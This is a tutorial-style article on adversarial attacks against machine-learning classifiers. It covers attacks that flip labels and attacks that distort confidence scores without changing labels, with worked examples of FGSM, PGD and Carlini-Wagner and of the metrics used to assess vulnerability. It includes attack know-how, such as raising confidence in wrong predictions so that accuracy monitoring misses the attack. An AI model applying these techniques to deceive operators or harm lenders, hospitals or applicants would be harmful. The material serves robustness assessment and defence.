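# Adversarial attacks on a classifier's predictions and on its confidence: how they are built and how vulnerability is assessed

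## Labels, confidence scores and the two targets of attack

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph, "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail, and "will repay" or "will default" for a loan applicant. Modern classifiers learn to do this from examples, and they usually return a confidence score with the label, meant to indicate how likely the label is to be correct. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input that makes the output wrong. Such attacks are older than today's neural networks. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), dates the first publication to 2004, when researchers beat linear spam filters by editing the body of the e-mail. Interest grew sharply around 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks fail under changes too small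 for a person to notice. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), describes one of the images from that work, a very slightly altered picture of a vehicle that the network classified as an ostrich.

Most research since then has focused on attacking the label, but the confidence score is a separate target. An attacker can change the scores while leaving every label as it was. Measuring the system's accuracy won't reveal such an attack, but decisions that depend on the scores will go wrong.

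### What a classifier returns

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. If zₖ is the logit of class k, its softmax value is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the largest softmax value, and the confidence is usually that value, here 0.67. The margin is the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, which is 1 here when measured in logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the softmax values, because these depend only on the differences between logits.

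This calculation does not ensure that a score of 0.67 means "right 67 times in 100". A classifier whose scores do have that meaning is calibrated. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) defines a calibrated classifier as one whose predicted label is correct for a fraction q of all the inputs on which it reports confidence q. A single prediction therefore can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, and checking calibration requires a collection of predictions with known answers.

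Some uses of the score don't require calibration. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, require only that the score rank predictions correctly, with those most likely to be wrong at the bottom. If a system reports 0.99 for predictions that are right nine times in ten and 0.90 for predictions that are right seven times in ten, it is poorly calibrated but ranks them correctly. An operator who sets a cut-off from past results can work with such a score, but a doctor who takes "99 per cent" at face value will trust it too much. An attack can spoil the ranking, the calibration or both, and which matters depends on who uses the score.

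### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

If there were no limit on the change, an attacker could simply replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a cat. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and state the norm used to measure it. Serban and colleagues list three common norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature (for an image, any single pixel value), however many features change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original input and the altered one, and the L0 norm is the number of features that differ. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses an L∞ budget of 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A claim that a classifier withstands attack means little unless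 it specifies both the norm and ε.

Serban and colleagues doubt that limiting attacks to small changes has much to do with security. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down, and in many systems no person looks at the inputs anyway. Their objection is reasonable for attacks on the label, but Galil and El-Yaniv give a separate reason to keep the changes small in attacks on the confidence score. Too large a change may move the input across the boundary between two classes, which would change the label, and the attack would no longer be hidden.

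The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. Papernot and colleagues rank attackers by how much they know. The strongest has the training data and the whole network. The next has only the network and its parameters, followed by one with similar data but no network, one who can submit inputs and read the outputs, and one who has only a record of past inputs and outputs. Most later work uses just two levels. A white-box attacker knows the model and its gradients, which show how to change each feature to raise or lower an output, while a black-box attacker can only send queries. Serban and colleagues add a grey-box level for partial knowledge, such as a good guess at which public dataset the developers used.

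Black-box systems may return confidence scores or only labels, and the difference matters a great deal to someone attacking the score. If the system returns scores, the attacker can see how the confidence changes. If it returns only labels, the attacker can confirm that the label is unchanged but cannot see whether the confidence has changed, and must use another model as a stand-in.

### Attacks on the label, on the confidence, and on uncertainty regardless of the label

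A prediction-targeted attack succeeds when the predicted label changes. The attacker may accept any wrong label or aim for a particular one. An attack that also lowers the reported uncertainty to get past a detector is still prediction-targeted, because it fails if the label stays the same.

A confidence-targeted attack distorts the confidence score without changing the predicted label. In Obadinma and colleagues' formulation, the attacker searches all inputs x̃ within distance ε of the original x for the one with the most distorted confidence, subject to ŷ(x̃) = ŷ(x), where ŷ is the predicted label. An underconfidence attack lowers the confidence and an overconfidence attack raises it. Because the constraint applies to the predicted label, not the true one, an input that was misclassified before the attack stays misclassified. For this reason, Obadinma and colleagues attack misclassified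 inputs as well as correctly classified ones, whereas attacks on the label start mainly from inputs that the classifier gets right.

A label-indifferent attack targets the uncertainty estimate and may or may not change the label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, by Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, studies this setting, in which the attacker wants to mislead whoever reads the uncertainty, "regardless of the correctness of the prediction". When judging a report of a successful uncertainty attack, it matters whether the labels changed, because if they did, an ordinary accuracy check might have detected the attack.

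Attacks on the confidence score were described as early as 2015, when Papernot and colleagues listed four goals for an attacker: confidence reduction, misclassification as any other class, targeted misclassification (producing inputs that the network puts in a chosen class) and source/target misclassification (making the network put one specific input in a chosen class). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) adopts this list and illustrates it with a stop sign, which the classifier may recognise with lower confidence, mistake for some other sign, or mistake for a "go" sign. Neither list includes raising the confidence of a wrong answer, which turns out to be more dangerous than reducing confidence in many systems.

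This goal received little attention for some years, probably because lowering confidence looked like an unfinished attack on the label. Serban and colleagues restated the goal in their 2018 survey and remarked that "it is not explored in the adversarial example literature". Galil and El-Yaniv then built an attack on confidence that deliberately leaves the label unchanged, and other groups extended it. By August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues considered the existence of such attacks "settled" and were asking which confidence signals, if any, survive them.

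### A linear classifier, worked through

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier with two classes, A and B, and no hidden layers. Let the input be a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with each of the 10,000 values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A positive total means class A, a negative total class B. The total is the difference between the two logits, so its size is the margin, and with two classes the softmax reduces to the logistic sigmoid:

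confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)).

Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, their absolute values sum to 200, and an image of class A has a margin of 3. The classifier's confidence in class A is then 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative weight, provided the pixels have that much room between black and white. Together, the 10,000 changes lower the total by 200 × ε, the most the budget allows. Bringing the total from 3 down to the boundary at 0 takes ε = 3/200 = 0.015, just under four steps on a 255-step grey scale, and any larger ε changes the label from A to B.

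With a budget of only 0.01, the attacker can lower the total by 2, to 1. The label is still A, but the confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.73. Reversing every sign instead raises the total to 5 and the confidence to 0.99. A test that counts changed labels at this budget would record no successful attack on this image in either case.

The effect on a decision depends on how the confidence score is used. Suppose the operator accepts every prediction with confidence of at least 0.9. The prediction for the image above is accepted before the attack and rejected after it. Another image is misclassified with a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, so the rule correctly rejects the prediction. An attack with the same budget of 0.01 raises the margin to 3 and the confidence to 0.95, and the wrong prediction is accepted. Neither attack changes a label, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Galil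 and El-Yaniv point out that changing how inputs rank by confidence takes a smaller perturbation than moving them across the decision boundary, and that an attack can partly succeed, since the ranking is already worse if one wrong prediction moves above one correct prediction.

Because the sigmoid flattens out as the margin grows, a push of 2 can lower the first image's confidence by 0.22 but raise it by only 0.04. The label constraint limits only attacks that lower confidence, since these move the input towards the boundary, while raising confidence moves it away. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 who wants to lower the first image's confidence has to stop early, because the full push would carry the total to −1 and change the label. With two classes, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5 while the label holds. With K classes the floor is 1/K, so with 100 classes an underconfidence attack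 has room to lower the confidence to 0.01.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. The attack works because its many tiny changes all shift the total in the same direction. The choice of norm also changes how strong the same classifier looks. An attacker with an L2 budget must move the image a distance of 1.5 to reach the boundary, while one with an L0 budget must change 150 pixels, if each can move across the whole range from black to white.

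Deep networks are not linear, so finding the best change to an input takes a search rather than the single calculation that is enough for a linear model. But Papernot and colleagues attribute adversarial inputs partly to the linearity of most components inside a deep network. The linear example is therefore a fair guide to the mechanism, though its numbers apply only to that example.

### Who uses the score, and what an attacker gains

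The simplest way to use a confidence score is to compare it with a threshold. In selective classification, the system answers only when the confidence passes the threshold, and otherwise rejects the input or refers it to a person. In other systems, a human reviewer sees the score and decides how closely to look, or a later program uses it as an input. Obadinma and colleagues mention that badly miscalibrated scores would do harm in tools that screen calls to child maltreatment hotlines and in detectors of anomalous behaviour.

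Ledda and colleagues classify the attacker's gains using two standard terms from computer security, integrity and availability. An overconfidence attack threatens integrity because the system lets through cases that it should have stopped. An underconfidence attack threatens availability because so many outputs look unreliable that people disregard the system or are overwhelmed by referrals. Their integrity example is a tool that counts people in surveillance video for the police and attaches an uncertainty to each count. In bad light the count may be too low, and officers who saw a high uncertainty would know to ignore it. If an attacker lowers the uncertainty, the officers believe the count. For availability, they imagine a doctor who gives extra time to tumour scans that the software marks as uncertain. An attacker who raises the uncertainty on every scan uses up the doctor's time.

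*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes a related case in which a hospital uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are enough for a diagnosis. The attacker raises the uncertainty for all patients, and the hospital orders unnecessary further analyses. The attacker needs no medical knowledge to do this, because every score is pushed in the same direction. An attacker who wants to lower confidence on right answers and raise it on wrong ones has to know, or guess, which answers are right, and white-box access does not provide that information.

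Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that approves the applicants its model most confidently predicts will not default, with a cut-off based on how much risk the lender will bear. A hostile party wants to drive the lender towards bankruptcy by getting it to approve as many future defaulters as possible. The lender monitors its model's accuracy, since a sudden fall would point to an attack. An ordinary label attack would therefore be detected, but an attack that raises confidence in the model's existing mistakes and lowers it for sound applicants would leave accuracy unchanged.

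*Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes a dishonest lender that alters its own model to lower the model's confidence for applicants from a group it wants to turn away, then refuses them on the ground that the model is unsure. The applicants' data are unchanged, so this falls outside the usual threat model, in which an outsider perturbs inputs within a fixed budget. It still belongs in an assessment, because a rule that lets a system abstain when uncertain gives its owner a respectable excuse for turning people away.

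The lending and hospital cases are thought experiments, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested an actual threshold on models that answer questions about images. They set the threshold to accept 10 per cent of wrong answers on clean data, then attacked the images while keeping every answer identical, character for character. The threshold then accepted up to 84.8 per cent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. That is the worst result under white-box access, but it shows how little protection a threshold offers when an attacker targets the confidence score.

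People do not apply a fixed cut-off to confidence scores, and their reactions are harder to predict. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied these reactions with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. They showed each of 297 participants about 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI system that was presented as real. The questions were invented and lacked a key piece of information, so participants could not know or look up the answers and had to rely mainly on the confidence score. For each question, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome.

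In its normal mode, the simulated AI was right 70 per cent of the time. Its confidence was between 45 and 85 per cent when it was right and between 20 and 55 per cent when it was wrong. The control group of 39 people saw only normal answers. A second group of 30 saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70 to 100 per cent, then 45 normal ones. A third group of 40 saw five right answers with a confidence of 10 to 40 per cent in place of the five wrong ones.

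During the five confident errors the participants followed the score and lost their bets. Afterwards the scores returned to normal, but the participants still staked less than the control group, 5 cents on average against 7, and judged the AI correctly 78 per cent of the time against 89. From the sixteenth question on, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that had seen confident errors and 4.2 for the group that had seen correct answers given with low confidence. In a further comparison, one confident error did not lower the stakes by a statistically significant amount, but three did. Distrust also spread from mathematics to trivia questions and from trivia to mathematics, though it was weaker on the kind of question where the AI had not made the errors.

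Obadinma and colleagues cite this study as evidence that confident errors lead people to rely too much on a system. That fits the five questions themselves, but the lasting effect was that people relied on the system too little. An overconfidence attack on a system with human readers may therefore benefit the attacker twice, because users first accept the system's mistakes and later distrust it even when it is right. The expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, would have been little help in detecting the problem. It was almost the same for every group because five unusual questions in 60 barely change an average.

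The study did not include an attacker. The experimenters placed the errors in one block, right and wrong bets carried equal stakes, and the participants were paid volunteers who knew their choices were being recorded. A radiologist, for whom missing a tumour is far worse than taking a second look, might react more strongly or differently. Dhuliawala and colleagues also note that people who consult a system only occasionally may forget a run of errors more easily than someone who sees 60 questions in under seven minutes.

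## Measuring the damage

An assessor measures an attack's damage by running the same labelled test inputs through the classifier twice, once clean and once attacked, and comparing the results. Some measures depend only on the predicted labels, some on the values of the confidence scores, and some only on the order of those scores. An attack can therefore ruin one measure and leave another unchanged.

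### Counting changed labels

Robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker has altered them within the budget ε:

robust accuracy = (attacked inputs labelled correctly) / N,

where N is the number of test inputs. The attack success rate is usually the fraction of originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and 60 of those survive the attack, its robust accuracy is 60 per cent and the success rate is 30/90, or 33 per cent. A second classifier that starts with 50 correct images and keeps 40 has a success rate of only 20 per cent, yet it gets fewer images right under attack than the first. A success rate therefore needs the clean accuracy beside it.

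Both figures also depend on how good the attack is, since a weak attack makes any classifier look robust. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) runs projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in many small gradient steps, for 20 steps and again for 100, because the longer run can show that the shorter one stopped too early. Its main benchmark is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but even this is unreliable on some models. Ledda and colleagues discuss one such model, whose best known robust accuracy, 64.2 per cent, came from a transfer attack, which uses inputs built to fool a different model.

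A confidence-targeted attack changes no labels, so its success has to be measured differently, for example as the fraction of previously rejected errors that the system now accepts. The 84.8 per cent that Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured is a rate of this kind.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the assessor sorts predictions into M bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the predictions:

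ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where Bₘ is the m-th bin and nₘ the number of predictions in it.

If a classifier makes ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.85, and eight are right, they fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.8, so the ECE is |0.8 − 0.85| = 0.05. If an attacker then lowers the confidence of the eight right predictions to 0.5 and raises that of the two wrong ones to 0.99, without changing any label, the predictions fall into two bins. The bin of right predictions has an accuracy of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, and the bin of wrong ones has an accuracy of 0 and a confidence of 0.99. The ECE rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.598, while the accuracy is still 0.8.

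Obadinma and colleagues prove that an attack of this kind cannot raise the ECE above 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. The attacker reaches that limit by giving every wrong prediction a confidence of 1 and every correct one a confidence of 1/K. With ten classes, the example's limit is 0.92.

The clean ECE of 0.05 is the lowest possible score on this test, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, because eight or nine of the ten predictions can be right but not eight and a half. Small samples inflate the ECE in this way, which is one reason to compare clean and attacked values on the same inputs rather than judge either alone.

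The choice of bins also affects the ECE. With a single bin covering the whole range, the attacked predictions would have a mean confidence of 0.598 (the match with the multi-bin ECE is a coincidence) and an accuracy of 0.8, giving an ECE of only 0.202. Underconfident and overconfident predictions cancel when they share a bin. Obadinma and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that only some binning schemes allow efficient estimates of the calibration error, and recommends bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Equal-width bins are a particular problem after an attack that pushes most scores into a narrow range, because a few bins then hold nearly all the data.

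Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, avoid bins altogether. Their Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error starts by sorting the predictions from lowest confidence to highest. Let hᵢ be the number of correct predictions among the first i, divided by N, and h̃ᵢ the sum of their confidences, also divided by N. Then

KS = maxᵢ |hᵢ − h̃ᵢ|.

In the attacked example, the eight right predictions come first and bring the two totals to 0.8 and 0.4, a gap of 0.4. The two wrong ones add nothing to the first total and 0.198 to the second, so the gap shrinks to 0.202. The KS error is the largest gap, 0.4, well below the ECE of 0.598. (Before the attack all ten confidences are tied, and comparing the totals after the whole group gives 0.05.)

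Gupta and colleagues show that the KS error equals the expected calibration error (ECE) if the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level or underconfident at every one. When the direction varies, overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel in the KS error. The results of Obadinma and colleagues fit this. For one network, both errors were 0.124 under a pure overconfidence attack, while an attack that pushed confidence in opposite directions for right and wrong predictions produced an ECE of 0.606 and a KS error of 0.497.

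Neither measure shows the direction of the error. Ledda and colleagues therefore use a signed ECE, which drops the absolute value and is positive for an underconfident classifier and negative for an overconfident one. The bins then hardly matter, because the weighted gaps add up to overall accuracy minus mean confidence. The signed version is therefore simple to compute, but it can easily mislead. In the attacked example it is 0.8 − 0.598 = 0.202, which looks like plain underconfidence even though the classifier is almost certain of both its mistakes.

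### Scoring the full set of probabilities

ECE and KS error, as used here, consider only the confidence in the predicted label. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) also use the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. With pᵢⱼ as the probability of class j for input i, and oᵢⱼ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others,

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − oᵢⱼ)²,

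NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln(probability given to the true class of input i).

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the NLL. Suppose the ten predictions above have two possible classes, so the rival class receives the remaining probability. Under the attack, the Brier score rises from 0.325 to 0.792, and the NLL from 0.51 to 1.48. The two wrong predictions account for about three fifths of the NLL under attack, because each gives the true class a probability of only 0.01.

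A single prediction can add at most 2 to the sum in the Brier score, but it can add any amount to the NLL. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.0001, the prediction adds 9.2. A few mistakes made with near-certainty can therefore dominate the NLL of a large test set, and an assessor who sees it jump should check how many inputs are responsible.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that both scores mix calibration with ranking. A worse score shows that the probabilities have become less accurate, but not whether a threshold on confidence will now let errors through. Both scores also need class probabilities, so they cannot assess a confidence score from a separate component.

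### Measuring rejection and ranking

A selective classifier has two figures at any threshold τ. Coverage is the fraction of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = (accepted predictions) / N,

selective risk = (accepted predictions that are wrong) / (accepted predictions).

Raising the threshold normally lowers the risk, but the system then answers fewer inputs. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it, the AURC, is the mean selective risk. On a finite test set with no tied scores,

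AURC = (1/N) Σₖ (errors among the k most confident predictions) / k, for k from 1 to N.

Suppose one of five predictions is wrong. If it has the lowest confidence, the selective risk is 0 when the system accepts one to four predictions and 1/5 when it accepts all five. The AURC is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.04. This is the lowest possible value at this accuracy, as a formula in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) confirms. If an attack gives the wrong prediction the highest confidence, the five risks become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the AURC rises to 0.457.

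The error rate is a useful benchmark for AURC. If a classifier has an error rate of 0.2 and its scores are random, its expected selective risk is 0.2 at every coverage, and its expected AURC is also 0.2. An AURC above the error rate therefore means that the scores rank predictions worse than chance. In one black-box test by Galil and El-Yaniv, a network with an error rate of 24 per cent had an AURC of 0.070 before the attack and 0.437 after it. They report AURC multiplied by 1,000, a common practice that can confuse readers comparing papers.

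Traub and colleagues criticise the AURC for giving too much weight to errors with high confidence. As the wrong prediction in the example moves from last place to first, the AURC rises from 0.04 to 0.09, 0.157, 0.257 and finally 0.457. The last step adds 0.2, four times as much as the first. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, N, instead of the number of accepted inputs. Averaging this ratio over all coverages gives the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. In the example, it rises from 0.04 to 0.2 in equal steps of 0.04. They interpret the AUGRC as the average risk of an undetected failure.

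The AURC's heavier weighting of high-confidence errors can be appropriate, since these errors are most harmful to a system that accepts only its few most confident answers. But a jump in AURC after an attack may reflect only a handful of inputs, and the AUGRC helps assessors detect this.

Both areas depend on accuracy as well as ranking. To isolate the ranking, researchers use the failure AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, it falls from 1 to 0. Because it ignores the number of errors, a less accurate classifier can score higher than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates right predictions from wrong ones. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation* subtracts the best possible AURC to try to isolate the ranking, but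 Traub and colleagues cite later work showing that the result still depends on accuracy.

### The uncertainty span

All the measures so far describe one attack with one aim. Ledda and colleagues proposed a measure that covers many aims at once. For each input they search for the perturbations within the budget that make the uncertainty as high and as low as possible, and call the range between the two values the uncertainty span. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

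H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes have equal shares.

The linear classifier from the previous section, for example, has a clean margin of 3, which gives an entropy of 0.19. With a budget of 0.01, the attacker can move the margin anywhere between 1 and 5, which changes the entropy to anywhere between 0.58 and 0.04. This span of 0.54 covers most of the possible range, since the maximum entropy for two classes is 0.69.

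For a whole dataset, Ledda and colleagues report the mean uncertainty span (MUS) and the mean of the squared spans (MSUS). For the same MUS, MSUS is higher when vulnerability is uneven. Two inputs with spans of 0.5 each have the same MUS as two with spans of 0 and 1, but the MSUS is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

Calculating the span does not require true labels, and its end points can be used to study more specific attacks. An assessor who has the labels can combine high uncertainty for correct predictions with low uncertainty for wrong ones. However, the search does not hold the predicted label fixed, so reaching part of the span may require changing the label, which would put that part out of reach for a confidence-targeted attack. Entropies are also hard to compare between datasets, since the maximum is 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand. A small span does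 not make a score useful either, since a classifier that always gave every class the same probability would have a span of zero.

As with robust accuracy, a weak search can make the model look more robust than it is, because the true span may be wider than the one the search found. For this reason, Ledda and colleagues marked the spans of the model on which AutoAttack had failed as potentially unreliable.

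### When the measures disagree

For example, a classifier with many classes might make five predictions. Four are right, with confidences of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and one is wrong, with a confidence of 0.65. An attack lowers every confidence by 0.3 without changing the predicted labels. With ten equal-width bins, the ECE rises from 0.158 to 0.338. The AURC remains at 0.04 because the predictions keep the same order when ranked by confidence.

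Whether this attack is harmful depends on the operator's rule. An operator who always accepts the most confident 80 per cent of predictions still accepts the four right answers. An operator who accepts predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 accepted four before the attack and accepts none after it. A selective risk quoted "at 80 per cent coverage" would not reflect the second operator's problem, because holding coverage fixed means choosing a new threshold after the attack.

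An attacker can also do the reverse, ruining the ranking without changing the ECE, by reordering scores within a bin. Suppose ten predictions have different confidences between 0.80 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.85, and two are wrong. If all ten share a bin, the ECE is 0.05 whichever two are wrong. But the AURC is 0.031 if the errors have the lowest confidences and 0.486 if they have the highest.

Galil and El-Yaniv's measurements show subtler disagreements between measures of damage. When they raised the budget of a black-box attack on one network from 0.005 to 0.05, the AURC worsened from 0.437 to 0.457 but the NLL improved from 2.62 to 2.49. On another network, the same increase worsened the AURC from 0.208 to 0.298, but the smaller budget did more harm at coverages above 0.6. An operator who accepts 70 per cent of inputs would therefore wrongly conclude from the AURC alone that the larger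 budget does more harm at that coverage.

An attack is most misleading when it improves the measure meant to detect it. Obadinma and colleagues ran an overconfidence attack on a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.028. The network was 96.6 per cent accurate, and the attack raised its mean confidence from 0.936 to 0.992. It went from being underconfident by about 0.030 on average to being overconfident by about 0.026, so its mean confidence ended slightly closer to its accuracy.

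High accuracy makes this outcome likely. If an attack gives every prediction a confidence of 1, the ECE equals the error rate, here 0.034. The clean ECE was already slightly higher than that, so even a complete overconfidence attack would have lowered it slightly. Yet the operator could no longer use confidence to tell the 34 errors in every thousand predictions from the rest.

The fall was small, and the figures are averages over three training runs, but the ECE fell under the black-box overconfidence attack in four of the six combinations of network and dataset in the main experiments. It rose clearly, from 0.052 to 0.124, for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. That network was only 88.1 per cent accurate, which left more room for miscalibration, and it was already overconfident before the attack.

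### What to report

The simplest remedy is to report mean confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, before and after the attack. In the first ECE example, mean confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.5 for right predictions and rises from 0.85 to 0.99 for wrong ones, which makes visible an attack that the signed ECE does not show. The signed ECE is still worth reporting alongside the ordinary ECE, because a change of sign identifies cases like Caltech-101.

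If the system uses a threshold, the assessor should set it on clean data, as the operator would, and report selective risk and coverage at that threshold under attack. If the system accepts no inputs, selective risk is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the assessor should report the zero coverage as the result. The AURC and AUGRC are more useful for comparing classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold.

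The report must also state what the attack targeted. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports robust accuracy, ECE and two AUROC figures together, so readers can see the trade-offs between them, but it measures them under AutoAttack, which targets the label. Under such an attack, ECE can rise just because accuracy falls. If accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.4 while every confidence stays at 0.85, ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Because AutoAttack does not target confidence, a good result under it is no evidence that the confidence would survive an attack that does.

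| Use of the output | Failure under attack | Measure that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts on the label alone | Correct labels become wrong | Robust accuracy; attack success rate with clean accuracy |
| The system accepts predictions above a fixed threshold | It accepts errors or refers too many sound cases | Selective risk and coverage at the threshold set on clean data |
| The system accepts a fixed share of inputs, most confident first | Errors move up the ranking | Selective risk at that coverage |
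| A developer compares classifiers before choosing a threshold | The score no longer separates right from wrong | AURC and AUGRC; failure AUROC for the ranking alone |
| A person takes the confidence at face value | Stated confidence no longer matches accuracy | ECE with its sign; mean confidence of right and wrong predictions |
| A later program uses the probabilities of all classes | The true class receives too little probability | Brier score and NLL |
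| A reviewer relies on an uncertainty value, and the attacker's aim is unknown | The attacker can move the value up or down at will | Uncertainty span, with a separate check for changed labels |

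## Building attacks that change the label

An attacker who wants to change the label searches for an input, within the budget, that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that rises as the output gets worse for the true class, and changes the input to raise it. The search can stop as soon as the label changes or continue, and this choice largely determines the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

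### One gradient step, then many

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single input is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the attacker knows the model, backpropagation (the procedure that also trains the network) yields the gradient of this loss with respect to every pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned that gradient into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

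x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Here L is the loss, y is the true class, and the sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear classifier, this is the calculation in the earlier worked example, and no other attack within the same L∞ budget does better. For a deep network, the attack relies on the loss continuing to rise in the same direction for the whole step, which is often close enough to true. In the best-known example, the image network GoogLeNet changed its label for an image from panda to gibbon after a step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

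Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves the result to the nearest input that the budget allows. With an L∞ budget, projecting just means clipping each pixel. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. Three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 0.52, a correction that FGSM cannot make. A second clip keeps every pixel between black and white. With an L2 budget, the attack follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shortens the total change whenever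 its length exceeds ε.

Iterating FGSM helps most when the attack is difficult. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compared FGSM with an iterated version on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. When any wrong label would do, both succeeded on every image with the same average change, 0.004 per pixel. When the attack had to produce a randomly chosen label, the iterated version succeeded 99 per cent of the time and FGSM only 2 per cent, even though any ε was allowed. A network's resistance to FGSM is therefore weak evidence that it is robust, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes FGSM as underestimating worst-case vulnerability.

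PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker repeats it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at widely separated inputs, but the final losses for each image were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much worse inputs. This helped to make PGD the standard benchmark attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it that way. However, agreement between runs doesn't prove that any of them found the worst input, because they can all fail if the gradients are useless.

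### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and make the loss as high as they can. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen label t. Their attack minimises

‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ ),

where zᵢ is the logit of class i. The first term keeps the change small. The difference inside f is the amount by which the target's logit trails that of its strongest rival. It is positive until the classifier predicts t, and then becomes negative as t moves ahead. Once t leads by κ, f stops falling, and the attack gains nothing by going further. With κ = 0 it settles at the boundary between the two classes, while a larger κ demands a more confident mistake.

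The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack hardly changes the image, and if it is too large, the attack reaches the target with a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh w + 1) and search over w, which can take any value.

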